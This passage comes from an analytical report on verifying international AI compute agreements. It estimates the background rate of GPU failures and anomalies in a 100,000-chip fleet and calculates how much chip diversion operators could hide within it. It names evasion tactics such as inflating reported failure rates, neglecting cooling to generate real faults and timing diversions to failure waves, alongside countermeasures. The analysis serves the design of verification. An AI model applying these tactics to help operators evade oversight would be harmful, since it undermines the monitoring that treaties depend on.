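Thirteen is a small count, and chance could easily have made it 9 or 18. The usual way to allow for this is the Poisson distribution, which describes how much a count varies when events are independent and their average rate is constant. If the true average for 35 million GPU-hours were 6.9, ByteDance would have found 13 or more defective GPUs only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 22.2, ByteDance would have found 13 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. Scaling this 95% range up to 876 million GPU-hours gives 170 to 560 defective GPUs a year.

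This range accounts only for chance variation in the count, not for any error from applying one company's record to another's chips. The seven faulty servers in Meta's later job imply only about 110 a year, below the whole range, probably because Meta's detection was weaker.

Lei and colleagues also saw the rate fall as ByteDance removed bad GPUs, so a verifier that starts checking an old fleet should expect more mismatches in the first year than later.

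These are numbers of chips that could fail a recomputation check, not numbers of mismatches.

### Traffic that changes pattern

At the Alibaba failure rate that Borrill cites, a fleet of 100,000 chips with one network link each would have about 680 lasting link failures a year. If links flap 33 times as often as they fail, the fleet would also have about 22,600 flaps a year.

The central value of 2,900 traffic anomalies a year in total is based on a guess that a network tap would notice one in ten flaps. The low value counts only the lasting failures, and the high value counts every flap.

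### The estimate in one table

The rates are events per million GPU-hours, or link-hours in the last row, in the order low, central, high.

| What the verifier sees | Measured rates | Main assumption | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in usage record | 12, 14, 33 interruptions | Every interruption leaves a gap | 10,500 | 12,300 | 29,200 |
| Chip stops answering | 6.9, 8.1, 33.9 server removals or failures | The verifier notices every one | 6,000 | 7,100 | 29,700 |
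| Serial number changes | 0.26, 0.59, 1.5 replacements | One new GPU per replacement | 230 | 520 | 1,300 |
| Attestation fails or is missing | 0.8, 1.4, 3.2 GSP failures | The guarantee processor fails as often as a GSP; none, half or all of the spares have old firmware | 700 | 1,500 | 4,100 |
| Chip could fail recomputation | 0.12, 0.37, 0.63 defective devices | Each faulty server at Meta had one bad GPU | 110 | 325 | 560 |
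| Traffic changes pattern | 0.8 link failures | 33 flaps per failure; taps notice 0%, 10% or 100% of them | 680 | 2,900 | 23,300 |

The central values add up to about 24,600 a year, but this sum counts many incidents more than once. A server that crashes can interrupt a job, stop communicating and come back with a new GPU, so one fault can appear in three rows. The number of separate incidents must be between the largest row, 12,300 a year, and the sum, or 34 to 67 a day. It is probably closer to the lower figure, because most removed servers had just interrupted a job.

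### What simple filters remove

Nobody could send inspectors after 34 anomalies a day, but most of them have explanations that a verifier could accept without a visit.

Error codes are the easiest to check. Seven of Lablup's 17 failures had no XID code, so filtering by code alone might leave around 40% of interruptions unexplained, or about 5,000 a year. With only 17 failures, the true unexplained share could be anywhere from about 18% to 67%.

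A reported error code is more convincing if the chip's behavior fits it. *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo* (2026), a paper about restoring AI services after GPU faults, lists the recovery step for each code. After XID 31 or 43, restarting the program is enough, and the model's data in GPU memory survives. After XID 48, 95 or 119, someone has to reset the GPU or reboot the server. After XID 79, the server needs a reboot or a repair. XID 31 alone would therefore be a weak explanation for a chip's two-day absence. This check should allow some leeway because published lists disagree. The same paper calls for a reset after XID 94, while Lablup treats restarting the session as sufficient.

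A full diagnosis by the operator explains far more interruptions than codes do. In Meta's later job, only 1.0% of the 678 interruptions had no known cause. Another 9.0% were communication timeouts, where the software stopped waiting without showing why. At these rates, about 130 of 12,300 interruptions would be unexplained, or 1,230 if timeouts are included. Salpekar and colleagues also caused about 1,500 failures on purpose to test how well their tools locate a fault. The tools identified the right server in 97.8% of cases and narrowed the search to a few servers in the rest. A verifier who received such results could at least trace a gap across thousands of chips to one machine.

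When a chip stops responding, the obvious check is whether the same chip comes back and passes attestation. Most would return quickly. Delta's H100 servers took 2.2 hours on average to return to service, so at most 2.2 ÷ 24 = 9% of outages could have lasted a day or longer, since a larger share would by itself push the average above 2.2 hours. With repairs that fast, no more than about 650 of the 7,100 incidents would still be open after a day.

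A reset is a less useful test for a chip that computes wrong answers. Lei and colleagues rebooted one faulty GPU, which then passed every test and corrupted data again a month later. Vendor diagnostics also miss many faults. In the ByteDance studies they found between 25% and 70% of defective GPUs, which would leave 100 to 240 of the 325 without a confirmed fault. Repeating the training work that raised the alarm works better, but it can take days.

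Repair records can account for new serial numbers. A record is fairly strong evidence if it names the old chip, the new chip and the fault, and the manufacturer confirms that the old chip arrived. No operator has published how complete its repair records are. If between 1% and 10% of entries were missing or wrong, 5 to 50 of the 520 replacements would remain in doubt.

| What the verifier sees | Central estimate | What clears it | Left after a year |
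|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in usage record | 12,300 | The operator names a cause | 130–1,230 |
| Chip stops answering | 7,100 | The same chip returns within a day | Up to 650 |
| Serial number changes | 520 | A matching repair record | 5–50 |
| Attestation fails or is missing | 1,500 | A reset or firmware update restores it | About 90 |
| Chip could fail recomputation | 325 | Vendor diagnostics find the fault | 100–240 |
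| Traffic changes pattern | 2,900 | The link recovers or has a repair record | 7–70 |

The attestation row assumes that 7% of failed guarantee processors do not recover, the same as the ratio of GPU replacements to server removals in the central estimate. The traffic row assumes that all link flaps clear on their own and that records of lasting link failures are as incomplete as those for GPUs.

Filters would remove more than 90% of the anomalies, leaving about 330 to 2,300 a year, or one to six a day. But the largest reduction, in usage gaps, depends on the operator's own diagnosis. A verifier who didn't trust that diagnosis would have to rely on error codes and would face roughly 5,000 unexplained gaps.

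### What the fleet is used for

The kind of work the chips do affects the estimate more than anything else. Training runs are long, closely supervised, and managed by a few experienced teams, while other fleets run many small jobs for many customers.

Belotti and Chang (2025), in *Keeping 20,000 GPUs healthy*, describe the pool of more than 20,000 GPUs that Modal rents from large cloud companies to run its customers' programs. In a comment on the post, reproduced in Hacker News' *Keeping 20k GPUs healthy*, one of them estimated that an H100 has a critical error, meaning one that forces a program restart and a GPU reset, about every 50 days, and an A100 every 65 days. In a fleet of 100,000 H100s, that rate would mean about 2,000 critical errors a day.

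| Fleet | What counts as an event | Per million GPU-hours | Per year in 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's large training jobs | Unplanned stop of the job | 12–20 | 10,500–17,300 |
| *DumpsterCluster*, serving models | Incident that disrupted service | 52 | 45,000 |
| Delta, shared by universities | Job fails within 20 seconds of a GPU error | 287 | 250,000 |
| Modal, H100s | Critical error | 833 | 730,000 |
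| Delta | Job fails for any reason | 15,300 | 13 million |

The Modal figure comes from an informal comment with no stated method, and it may include errors that a program restart would have fixed. It is still close to the 855 errors per million GPU-hours on Delta's H100s, though user programs probably caused most of those. The commenter thought that only a minority of the failures were permanent hardware problems and that many came from running GPUs too close to their limits.

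The last row assumes that a verifier treats every job that ends early as suspicious. About 179,000 of the 1.4 million jobs on Delta failed, and the GPU was a likely cause in only 3,359 of them. Usage gaps are therefore a poor warning sign on shared clusters, where people often stop or crash their own programs. A failure there usually affects only a few GPUs, since 98% of Delta's jobs used four or fewer, whereas an interruption in a large training job can leave a gap on 32,000 chips at once.

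If the whole fleet ran training jobs of 32,000 GPUs at 12 interruptions per million GPU-hours, each chip would have about 3,400 gaps in its record a year, because each interruption stops the whole job. A verifier who counted gaps chip by chip would count more than 300 million a year from only 10,500 incidents. The verifier therefore needs to group gaps by job, which requires knowing which chips belong to each job. A restart can change which chips a job uses. Salpekar and colleagues describe a simple form of restart in which the job returns all its GPUs to Meta's internal cloud and requests a new set.

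### Chip generation, operator skill and idle chips

A newer chip can have fewer errors of one type and more of another. Moving from A100s to H100s on Delta cut GSP errors by a factor of almost 300 but raised uncorrectable memory errors from 3.5 to 11.3 per million GPU-hours. For 100,000 chips, that would be an increase from about 3,100 to 9,900 memory errors a year. Lablup's failure rate for B200s, which are newer still, would mean 22,400 failures a year, but that rate is based on only 17 failures.

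Failure rates depend on a chip's age as well as its generation. Epoch AI notes that new hardware usually fails more often during a break-in period, and it treats Llama 3's figures as coming from a cluster past that stage. The central estimate therefore describes a fleet that is also past it. Delta logged errors about ten times as often during its testing period, so a fleet that installs many new chips every year would have more anomalies than the table shows.

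Replacing GPUs by the tray could multiply the number of new serial numbers even if the failure rate stayed the same. If technicians swap a whole tray of four GPUs to fix one, the 520 replacements would put about 2,100 new GPUs in the racks.

Operators with the same hardware can have very different interruption rates. *Nemotron-H* (2025), Nvidia's report on a family of language models, credits a monitoring service with making failures 3.3 times less frequent. The service identifies the server that caused a failure and excludes it from the next attempt, so it does not stop the job repeatedly. If the central estimate of 12,300 interruptions a year describes operators who already do this, operators who do not could have about 40,000.

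Meta's interruption rate also appears to have fallen over time. According to Borrill, OPT-175B, an earlier Meta model trained on 992 A100s, needed a restart every 14 hours. That is 72 per million GPU-hours, compared with 19.7 for Llama 3 and 12.0 for the later job. Some of the OPT-175B restarts may have been deliberate, so the real improvement could be smaller. Borrill also cites a cluster of 3,000 GPUs that went 56.6 hours between failures at its best, or 5.9 failures per million GPU-hours. A fleet of 100,000 chips would have 63,000 interruptions a year at the OPT-175B rate and 5,200 at the 3,000-GPU cluster's best rate.

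Better operation mostly prevents repeat incidents, so it should reduce the number of interruptions much more than the number of broken chips. An operator who catches defective GPUs sooner might even replace more of them at first.

Idle chips lower the estimate. The 876 million GPU-hours assume that every chip works all year, but Delta's A100s averaged 51% utilization and its H100s 41%. Lablup cites a median of about 52% on Microsoft's clusters. If the chips were idle half the time, there would be about 6,200 interruptions a year instead of 12,300, and fewer wrong results, because an idle chip computes nothing that a verifier could recheck. Other anomalies would change less. Cui and colleagues note that memory and link errors can occur on GPUs with no work, and an idle chip can still miss a location check. Operators might also keep spare chips busy. Epoch AI suggests using them for low-priority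 work that can be stopped at any time, which would also have to appear in the usage record.

### Published projections for 100,000-GPU clusters

The central estimate of 12,300 interruptions a year equals one every 43 minutes. Published projections for clusters of 100,000 GPUs all give a higher rate, one every 18 to 30 minutes.

| Source | Time between failures | Failures per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
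| Epoch AI | 30 minutes | 17,500 | Llama 3's interruptions |
| *MCCL* | Under 30 minutes | About 20,000 | Each network link lasts five years on average |
| Salpekar and colleagues | 18 minutes | 29,200 | Meta's estimate or production data |

Epoch AI divided Llama 3's GPU-hours by its 419 interruptions and got one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours. This matches the upper end of the 10,500 to 17,300 range because it uses the same record. Epoch AI describes the figure as the failure rate of a single H100, but the 419 interruptions include software bugs and host maintenance. Counting only the 268 interruptions that Meta traced to GPU problems gives one per 79,000 GPU-hours, or about 11,000 a year. Lablup repeats the half-hour estimate as a projection from current GPU failure rates.

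*MCCL* (2026), a paper about the software that GPUs use to exchange data, reaches a similar number from an assumed link lifetime. It cites an estimate that even if each link between a network card and a switch lasted five years on average, a job on 100,000 GPUs would fail in less than half an hour. The arithmetic is right, since 100,000 links that each fail once in 43,800 hours produce a failure every 26 minutes. But the five-year lifetime is an assumption made for illustration, and measured failure rates are much lower. At Alibaba's rate of 0.057% a month, a link would last about 146 years on average, and the cluster would lose one every 13 hours. Network switches and cables caused 36 interruptions in Meta's later job and 35 in Llama 3's. At those rates, a fleet of 100,000 chips would have 560 to 1,450 such interruptions a year, compared with 20,000 link failures under the five-year assumption.

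The gap might come from different definitions of failure. Alibaba's rate and the industry ratio imply 22,600 flaps a year, close to the 20,000 failures a year expected from a five-year link life. A five-year life would therefore be reasonable if it meant the time until a link first flaps. The match could be a coincidence, but a verifier who applied a link-failure figure to the wrong event could still be off by a factor of about 30.

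The 18-minute figure is harder to dismiss because it comes from a company that has run jobs at this size. A job that large seems to fail more often than we would expect from Meta's 32,000-GPU job. Two possible causes, both guesses, are that the network has to connect GPUs in several buildings and that starting so many connections gives the software more chances to time out. Until operators publish the causes, a verifier should use different baselines for the same number of chips, with around 12,300 interruptions a year if the fleet runs several jobs of the size Meta has documented in detail and up to 29,200 if it runs one job across all the chips.

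## How much tampering the background could hide

To separate tampering from ordinary failures, a verifier would need to know exactly how many anomalies an honest fleet produces each month, so that it could subtract them from the total and investigate the rest. That number fluctuates, and the verifier gets its average mostly from the operators it has to check. Cheaters could therefore hide some tampering in the fluctuations and much more by reporting a false average.

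### Servers that fail again and again

A few servers, which engineers at Meta call "lemon nodes", cause much of the trouble in a cluster. To find them on the company's two research clusters, the engineers looked for servers with unusually many error codes, repair tickets and failed jobs. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* reports 24 on the larger cluster and 16 on the smaller. The 24 made up 1.2% of the larger cluster's servers but took part in 13% of its daily jobs. Once the engineers began isolating and replacing lemon nodes, the failure rate of jobs on 512 or more GPUs fell from 14% to 4%. Hardware tests confirmed a fault in more than 85% of the lemon nodes, most often in a GPU or in the server's main memory. The tests found no cause for the repeated failures of the others, up to six servers.

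Silent data corruption is also concentrated. The 37 interruptions that Salpekar and colleagues traced to seven servers average 5.3 per server.

Lablup's exclusion record is weak evidence of the same pattern, although three of its 63 servers accounted for more than half of all exclusions across 224 training sessions. Servers can be excluded without having failed, since a job on 60 servers has to leave out three of the 63 even if all of them are healthy. Lablup also found that when the three servers were outside the main job, they spent between 69% and 100% of that time in the small sessions that operators use to isolate a server. One decision to isolate a server could therefore exclude it from many sessions. Those decisions can also be wrong. At Meta, how often users avoided a server did not correlate strongly with how often it failed. Lablup's ten failures with error codes, which occurred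 on seven servers, are a better guide to how often faults repeat.

Scheduling software can turn a single fault into hundreds of interrupted jobs. On Meta's research clusters, one job on 1,024 GPUs kept failing and went back into the queue 35 times. It had high priority, so its restarts pushed 548 other jobs off their GPUs. A verifier who treated every job that ended early as suspicious would have counted almost 600 anomalies.

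### Failures that depend on a chip's age

Zheng and colleagues report that 25% of the SDC cases at ByteDance turned up in tests before deployment, 25% in the first two months of service, 10% in the next four months, and 40% after about a year.

Suppose a fleet starts work on a single day and 400 of its chips eventually prove defective. If they followed ByteDance's pattern, 100 would fail the tests before deployment. The verifier would then see about 50 new cases a month for two months, about 10 a month for the next four, and a wave of 160 about a year after the start. A verifier who took the quiet months as normal would mistake the wave for an attack, and a cheater who knew the pattern could wait and tamper during it.

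A fleet built up gradually would have a smoother count, because its chips would reach each age at different times. ByteDance's percentages are based on a few dozen GPUs at most. Zheng and colleagues note that the timing depends on the GPU generation, cooling, workload and maintenance. The wave at one year could also be partly due to ByteDance buying many of its GPUs at about the same time.

Once a GPU starts corrupting data, its error rate usually rises, so an operator who leaves it in service will see its errors come closer together.

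### Causes that affect many chips at once

Sometimes many servers fail in the same week from a shared cause. In late 2023, a driver bug was the main source of job failures on Meta's larger research cluster. A faulty code change also made GSPs time out until a driver patch fixed the problem. In early summer 2024, network link failures on a few servers raised the failure rate on both clusters. The firmware bug that disabled drives in Meta's later training job is another example.

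Heat and manufacturing batches could have similar effects, although the evidence for them is weaker. Meta's engineers list overheating as a likely reason for a GPU becoming unavailable, and a broken cooling unit would presumably affect neighboring servers at the same time. Chips from a bad batch might all start to fail at about the same age.

Failures that share a cause can change the monthly count far more than chance does. Meta's larger research cluster had about 2,000 servers and averaged 6.5 failures per 1,000 server-days, or about 390 a month. If the failures were independent, the count would rarely fall outside the range of 330 to 450. The measured rate ranged from 2.5 to 17.5 failures per 1,000 server-days, equivalent to 150 to 1,050 a month. Some of that variation came from Meta's improved health checks, not from new faults.

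### Overdispersion

Monthly counts of events that come in clusters vary more than counts of independent events. Statisticians call this overdispersion and measure it by dividing the variance of the counts by their average. The ratio is 1 for independent events at a steady rate.

The ratio for clustered events follows from a short calculation. Suppose that clusters begin independently of one another, with λ clusters a month on average, and that each cluster contains S events. A cluster of five events adds five to the count at once. Multiplying a count by five multiplies its variance by 25, so large clusters add much more to the variance than to the average:

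average = λ × E[S]

variance = λ × E[S²]

variance ÷ average = E[S²] ÷ E[S] = E[S] + Var(S) ÷ E[S]

Here E means the average over all clusters and Var the variance. Var(S) cannot be negative, so the ratio is at least the average cluster size. For the 37 interruptions on seven servers, the ratio is at least 5.3.

The true ratio depends on how the 37 interruptions were divided among the seven servers. If five servers had five each and two had six, the ratio would be 5.3. If one server had 31 and the others had one each, it would be 26. Lablup's coded failures were less clustered, with three on one server, two on another and one on each of five others, which gives a ratio of 18 ÷ 10 = 1.8.

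These ratios assume that all of a server's failures fall within the period the verifier counts. Salpekar and colleagues' job probably lasted about ten weeks, so a monthly count would split some clusters of failures and lower the ratio, while shared causes would raise it. A ratio of five is therefore a plausible working figure for a fleet whose operator is slow to remove bad servers, but it is inferred from one type of fault in one job.

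### The smallest visible excess

Verifiers need to know how many extra events a cheater could add before the monthly count looked abnormal. A common convention is to call a count abnormal if it is more than three standard deviations above the average. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so:

smallest visible excess = 3 × √(ratio × monthly average)

Three is only an example. The alarm threshold should depend on the consequences of false alarms.

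If interruptions were as frequent per chip as in Llama 3's training, and each one made a server stop responding, a fleet of 100,000 chips would have roughly 1,400 such incidents a month.

Independent incidents: 3 × √1,400 = 112

Fivefold variance: 3 × √(5 × 1,400) = 251

The central estimate for silent chips was lower, at 7,100 incidents a year, or about 590 a month. The table shows the formula applied to that figure and to two counts of individual GPUs.

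| What the verifier counts | Monthly average | Visible excess, independent | Visible excess, fivefold variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent-chip incidents, at Llama 3's rate | 1,400 | 112 | 251 |
| Silent-chip incidents, central estimate | 590 | 73 | 163 |
| Replaced GPUs | 43 | 20 | – |
| Newly found SDC-defective GPUs | 27 | 16 | – |

The last two rows have no figure for fivefold variance because an operator normally replaces a GPU or finds it defective only once.

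An excess of exactly this size would trigger the alarm only about half the time, since the background count might be below average that month. To be detected 98% of the time, an excess would have to be about five standard deviations, or 272 incidents in the central case with fivefold variance.

A silent-chip incident usually involves a server with eight GPUs. In the central case, 163 extra incidents could therefore hide the removal of about 1,300 GPUs in a month, if the verifier only counted incidents and never checked whether the chips came back.

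### Steady cheating over a longer period

A cheater could not repeat this every month. If the average stays the same and the fluctuations in different months are independent, the excess grows in proportion to time, while the standard deviation grows only with its square root. Over a year, the smallest visible excess in the central case is:

3 × √(5 × 7,100) = 565 incidents

Over a year, a cheater could hide about 4,500 GPUs in random fluctuations, much less than twelve times the monthly figure. If the total kept growing in this way, a cheater relying only on these fluctuations would need about 13 years to gather 16,384 GPUs, the size of the cluster that trained Llama 3.

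These calculations assume a steady underlying rate, and shared causes change the rate. Suppose it varies by 10% from month to month, an assumed figure that is small next to the swings on Meta's research cluster. This adds the square of 10% of the average to the variance:

3 × √(5 × 590 + 59²) = 241 incidents

Counting more chips would help only partly, because repeat failures on individual servers average out as a fleet grows, while a driver bug affects every server that runs the driver. With a 10% variation in the failure rate, the smallest excess a verifier could detect is at least 30% of the monthly average, however large the fleet is. A verifier can lower this limit only by finding out what caused each change in the rate.

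### Counting devices instead of events

Counting each faulty machine once removes the clusters caused by machines that fail repeatedly. If Meta's later job were scaled to 100,000 chips, its seven bad servers would become about nine a month, causing 47 interruptions.

Counting interruptions: 3 × √(5.3 × 47) = 47

Counting servers: 3 × √9 = 9

If each tampered chip causes a single anomaly, a verifier who counts interruptions could miss about 47 tampered chips a month. A verifier who counts affected servers could miss about nine, provided each chip is in a different server. Counting servers has no advantage if each tampered chip causes as many anomalies as a faulty one, because the 47 extra interruptions would then come from only about nine chips.

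Counting failed chips instead of failures does not remove the effect of shared causes, since a bad batch makes many chips fail. It also requires the verifier to know whether two failures came from the same chip. The chip's attestation key can establish that. The slot number is not enough, because a repair may have replaced the chip between failures.

An average of 325 SDC-defective GPUs a year would hide about 54 tampered ones, far too few to train a leading model. But someone who wants to open a chip in a laboratory and extract its key needs only one, and counting failures would not reveal the loss of a single chip.

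### Who supplies the average

Everything so far assumes that the verifier knows the failure rate without tampering. But operators supply nearly all the data, and they choose what to publish. TeleChat2's developers, for example, gave an average for the later stages of training, when failures were rare. Today a low failure rate is good publicity. Under a treaty, operators would have an incentive to report high rates instead, because a higher expected rate would give them more room to hide tampering.

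Published data would make an exaggerated failure rate hard to challenge. At the rates of Meta's two research clusters, which used the same type of GPU, 100,000 chips would have 10,700 or 29,700 failures a year. An operator whose true rate matched the lower one could claim the higher one and hide 19,000 false failures a year. Random fluctuations in the central case would hide only 565.

If an operator overstated the central rate by 10%, it could pass off 710 server removals a year (about 5,700 GPUs) as failures. It would accumulate the equivalent of Llama 3's cluster in just under three years instead of 13.

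An operator could inflate the failure rate that a verifier treats as normal without forging any records. It could start diverting chips before the verifier began measuring, so that the diversions were counted in that rate. It could also neglect cooling and keep using nodes that fail repeatedly, so that its chips really did fail more often, and then hide diversions among the genuine faults. Modern training methods that keep running when some servers fail would make this second strategy more practical, because the extra failures would waste less work.

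### Comparing operators

The verifier could compare each operator with others that use the same chips. But a gap as wide as the one between Meta's two clusters would not be evidence of cheating. Meta also replaced GPUs about three times as often in the less reliable cluster, and its engineers suggest that heavier workloads may explain both differences. Hardware age could also contribute.

Comparing fleets is more useful for testing an operator's explanation. If an operator blames a rise in failures on a driver bug, other fleets with the same driver should see a rise too. If the operator blames heavy use, the fleet should have more failures of several kinds, as Meta's busier cluster had more job failures and more GPU replacements. A fleet that lost many more chips than others but had an ordinary rate of memory and link errors would deserve a closer look.

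The distribution of failures across machines could also help detect tampering. Real faults tend to recur on the same servers, while diverted chips each disappear once. A list of failures spread evenly across thousands of servers, with no repeat failures, might therefore be invented or include diversions. But a careful forger could copy the usual pattern, and an honest operator who removed bad servers quickly would also have few repeat failures.

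All of these comparisons need several independent fleets. If one government controlled every data center in its country, it could exaggerate the failure rate in all of them. If those data centers used domestic chips that nobody else bought, the verifier would have nothing to compare them with.

### Signed device logs

An operator can edit an ordinary error log but could not easily forge one that the chip signed with its own key. Signed logs would let a verifier confirm many memory and link errors without trusting the operator.

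The main limitation of signed logs is that a GPU must be running to sign them, so the record stops when the GPU fails, just as it does when someone unplugs it. Even on Meta's research clusters, where health checks were thorough, some server failures had no matching health-check event, probably because the server had stopped responding. Signed logs also would not help with silent data corruption, which leaves no trace in a GPU's health data.

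Existing chips lack suitable logs. Nvidia's H100 counts operations and data transfers, but Ansari notes that firmware interfaces can access these counters and that Nvidia designed them for debugging. Ansari compares three ways to meter a chip's work and considers adapting these counters the weakest against a determined adversary. A sophisticated operator could also cause real errors on purpose, for instance by overheating a chip until it produced a signed, truthful fault report.

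Other records can support a chip's log. When a GPU falls off the bus, the server may record an error on its internal connection, the driver may record XID 79, and the server's separate management controller may log a critical interrupt. Genuine faults often leave only some of these records. On Meta's two clusters, only 21% and 49% of internal connection errors came with both of the others. A verifier who required all three would reject more than half of the genuine faults on each cluster.

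### Accounting for every dead chip

Statistics matter less if the operator has to produce each chip it says has failed. Nuclear inspectors work in a similar way. Baker (2023) explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that states declare the amount and location of their nuclear material, and inspectors regularly check the declarations. Baker suggests that verified accounts of advanced chips could play a similar role in AI treaties.

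Chips are easier to account for than uranium in one respect, because they are separate objects with individual identities. But a diverted chip leaves no trace comparable to the particles that centrifuge enrichment scatters, which inspectors can detect some distance away. If the accounts miss the diversion, the verifier may not get another chance to notice it.

For dead chips, accounting could work as follows:

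1. The operator reports a failed chip's identity and location as soon as it removes the chip from service.
2. The chip goes into sealed storage on site, and the operator receives a replacement.
3. Inspectors check the chip's identity and test whether it is really dead.
4. The manufacturer repairs the chip or someone destroys it in front of witnesses.

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is a partial precedent for the storage step. It provided for continuous monitoring of stored centrifuges, with inspectors using methods such as counting and numbering items at some covered facilities.

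The number of failed chips to inspect would be manageable. At the central estimate of 520 replacements a year, and with 30 days between a failure and an inspection, about 43 chips would be awaiting inspection at any time. If 5 to 50 replacements a year had incomplete records, they could hide the diversion of tens of chips a year, not thousands. More chips would be removed if technicians replaced whole trays, but most of those chips would still work and could prove their identity by attestation.

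The weak point is checking a dead chip's identity, because the chip cannot sign a challenge. Inspectors would have to rely on a serial number or some other physical mark, and a cheating operator might copy that mark onto another dead chip, hand over the copy and keep the working original. The verifier could make this harder by recording physical details of each chip at the factory, such as tiny irregularities in its surface, but this would have to be done before the chips were sold.

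A chip that the accounts list as dead might also still work. Inspectors could not rely on the operator's diagnosis, and vendor tests miss many GPUs that silently corrupt data, so an honest operator might be unable to show why it had retired one. Destroying every retired chip would ensure that none still worked, but the manufacturer could have repaired some of them.

Accounts cover only declared chips. Baker found that an earlier nuclear safeguards system, which focused on declared facilities, repeatedly failed to detect secret ones. Careful accounting would make it hard to supply a secret data center from a declared fleet, but it would not reveal one stocked with chips that were never declared.

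### Random physical inspections

Inspectors could visit randomly chosen slots and check that each contains the right chip. The formula for sampling declared work also applies here. If 1% of a fleet's chips are missing, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one affected slot. If only 0.1% are missing, which is 100 chips out of 100,000, the chance falls to 26%, and inspectors would need about 3,000 checks to reach 95%.

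Some gaps would have innocent causes. With about 155 chips silent at any moment, inspectors making 300 checks per visit would find a silent one on roughly every other visit. They would need an up-to-date repair record to tell whether its absence was legitimate. The operator should have to file that record before learning which slots the inspectors had chosen, so that it could not invent a repair to explain an empty slot.

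Given enough notice, an operator could bring diverted chips back before inspectors arrived. The Additional Protocol, a supplementary nuclear safeguards agreement, cut the notice for inspections of declared facilities from 24 hours to two. Two hours would be too little time to return a chip from abroad, but an operator might still move one between nearby buildings.

Routine random inspections have a political advantage over inspections triggered by suspicious failure rates. Under its basic agreements, the International Atomic Energy Agency may make special inspections when it has doubts about a country, but Baker found that it rarely does, because governments generally expect credible evidence of a violation first. A verifier whose only evidence was an unusual failure count could face the same obstacle. Random inspections need no accusation, so the verifier could carry them out even when the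 failure rate looked normal.

Inspectors can also ask for documents. When the agency questioned Syria about some suspicious material, Syria said it was for radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed its use as acid filtration. Inspectors could check a claim about failed GPUs in the same way, using repair invoices, customs forms and the manufacturer's receipts.

### Evidence from people

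An operator usually needs people to maintain a false failure rate. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification, three of which rely on people instead of devices: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They list data center maintenance staff and suppliers' employees among those who would know about hidden computing. Technicians who replace GPUs every week would have a fair idea of how many fail, and interviewers could compare their accounts with the operator's figures.

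This evidence does not depend on the chip or on the operator's logs, so it could expose an exaggerated baseline that had passed every statistical test. But Baker and colleagues rate the effectiveness of whistleblower programs as unclear, because it depends on how many people take part in the deception and how loyal they are. Only a few people may know about a small diversion. Deliberately running the hardware badly would involve more staff, but many of them could believe that their employer was just careless.
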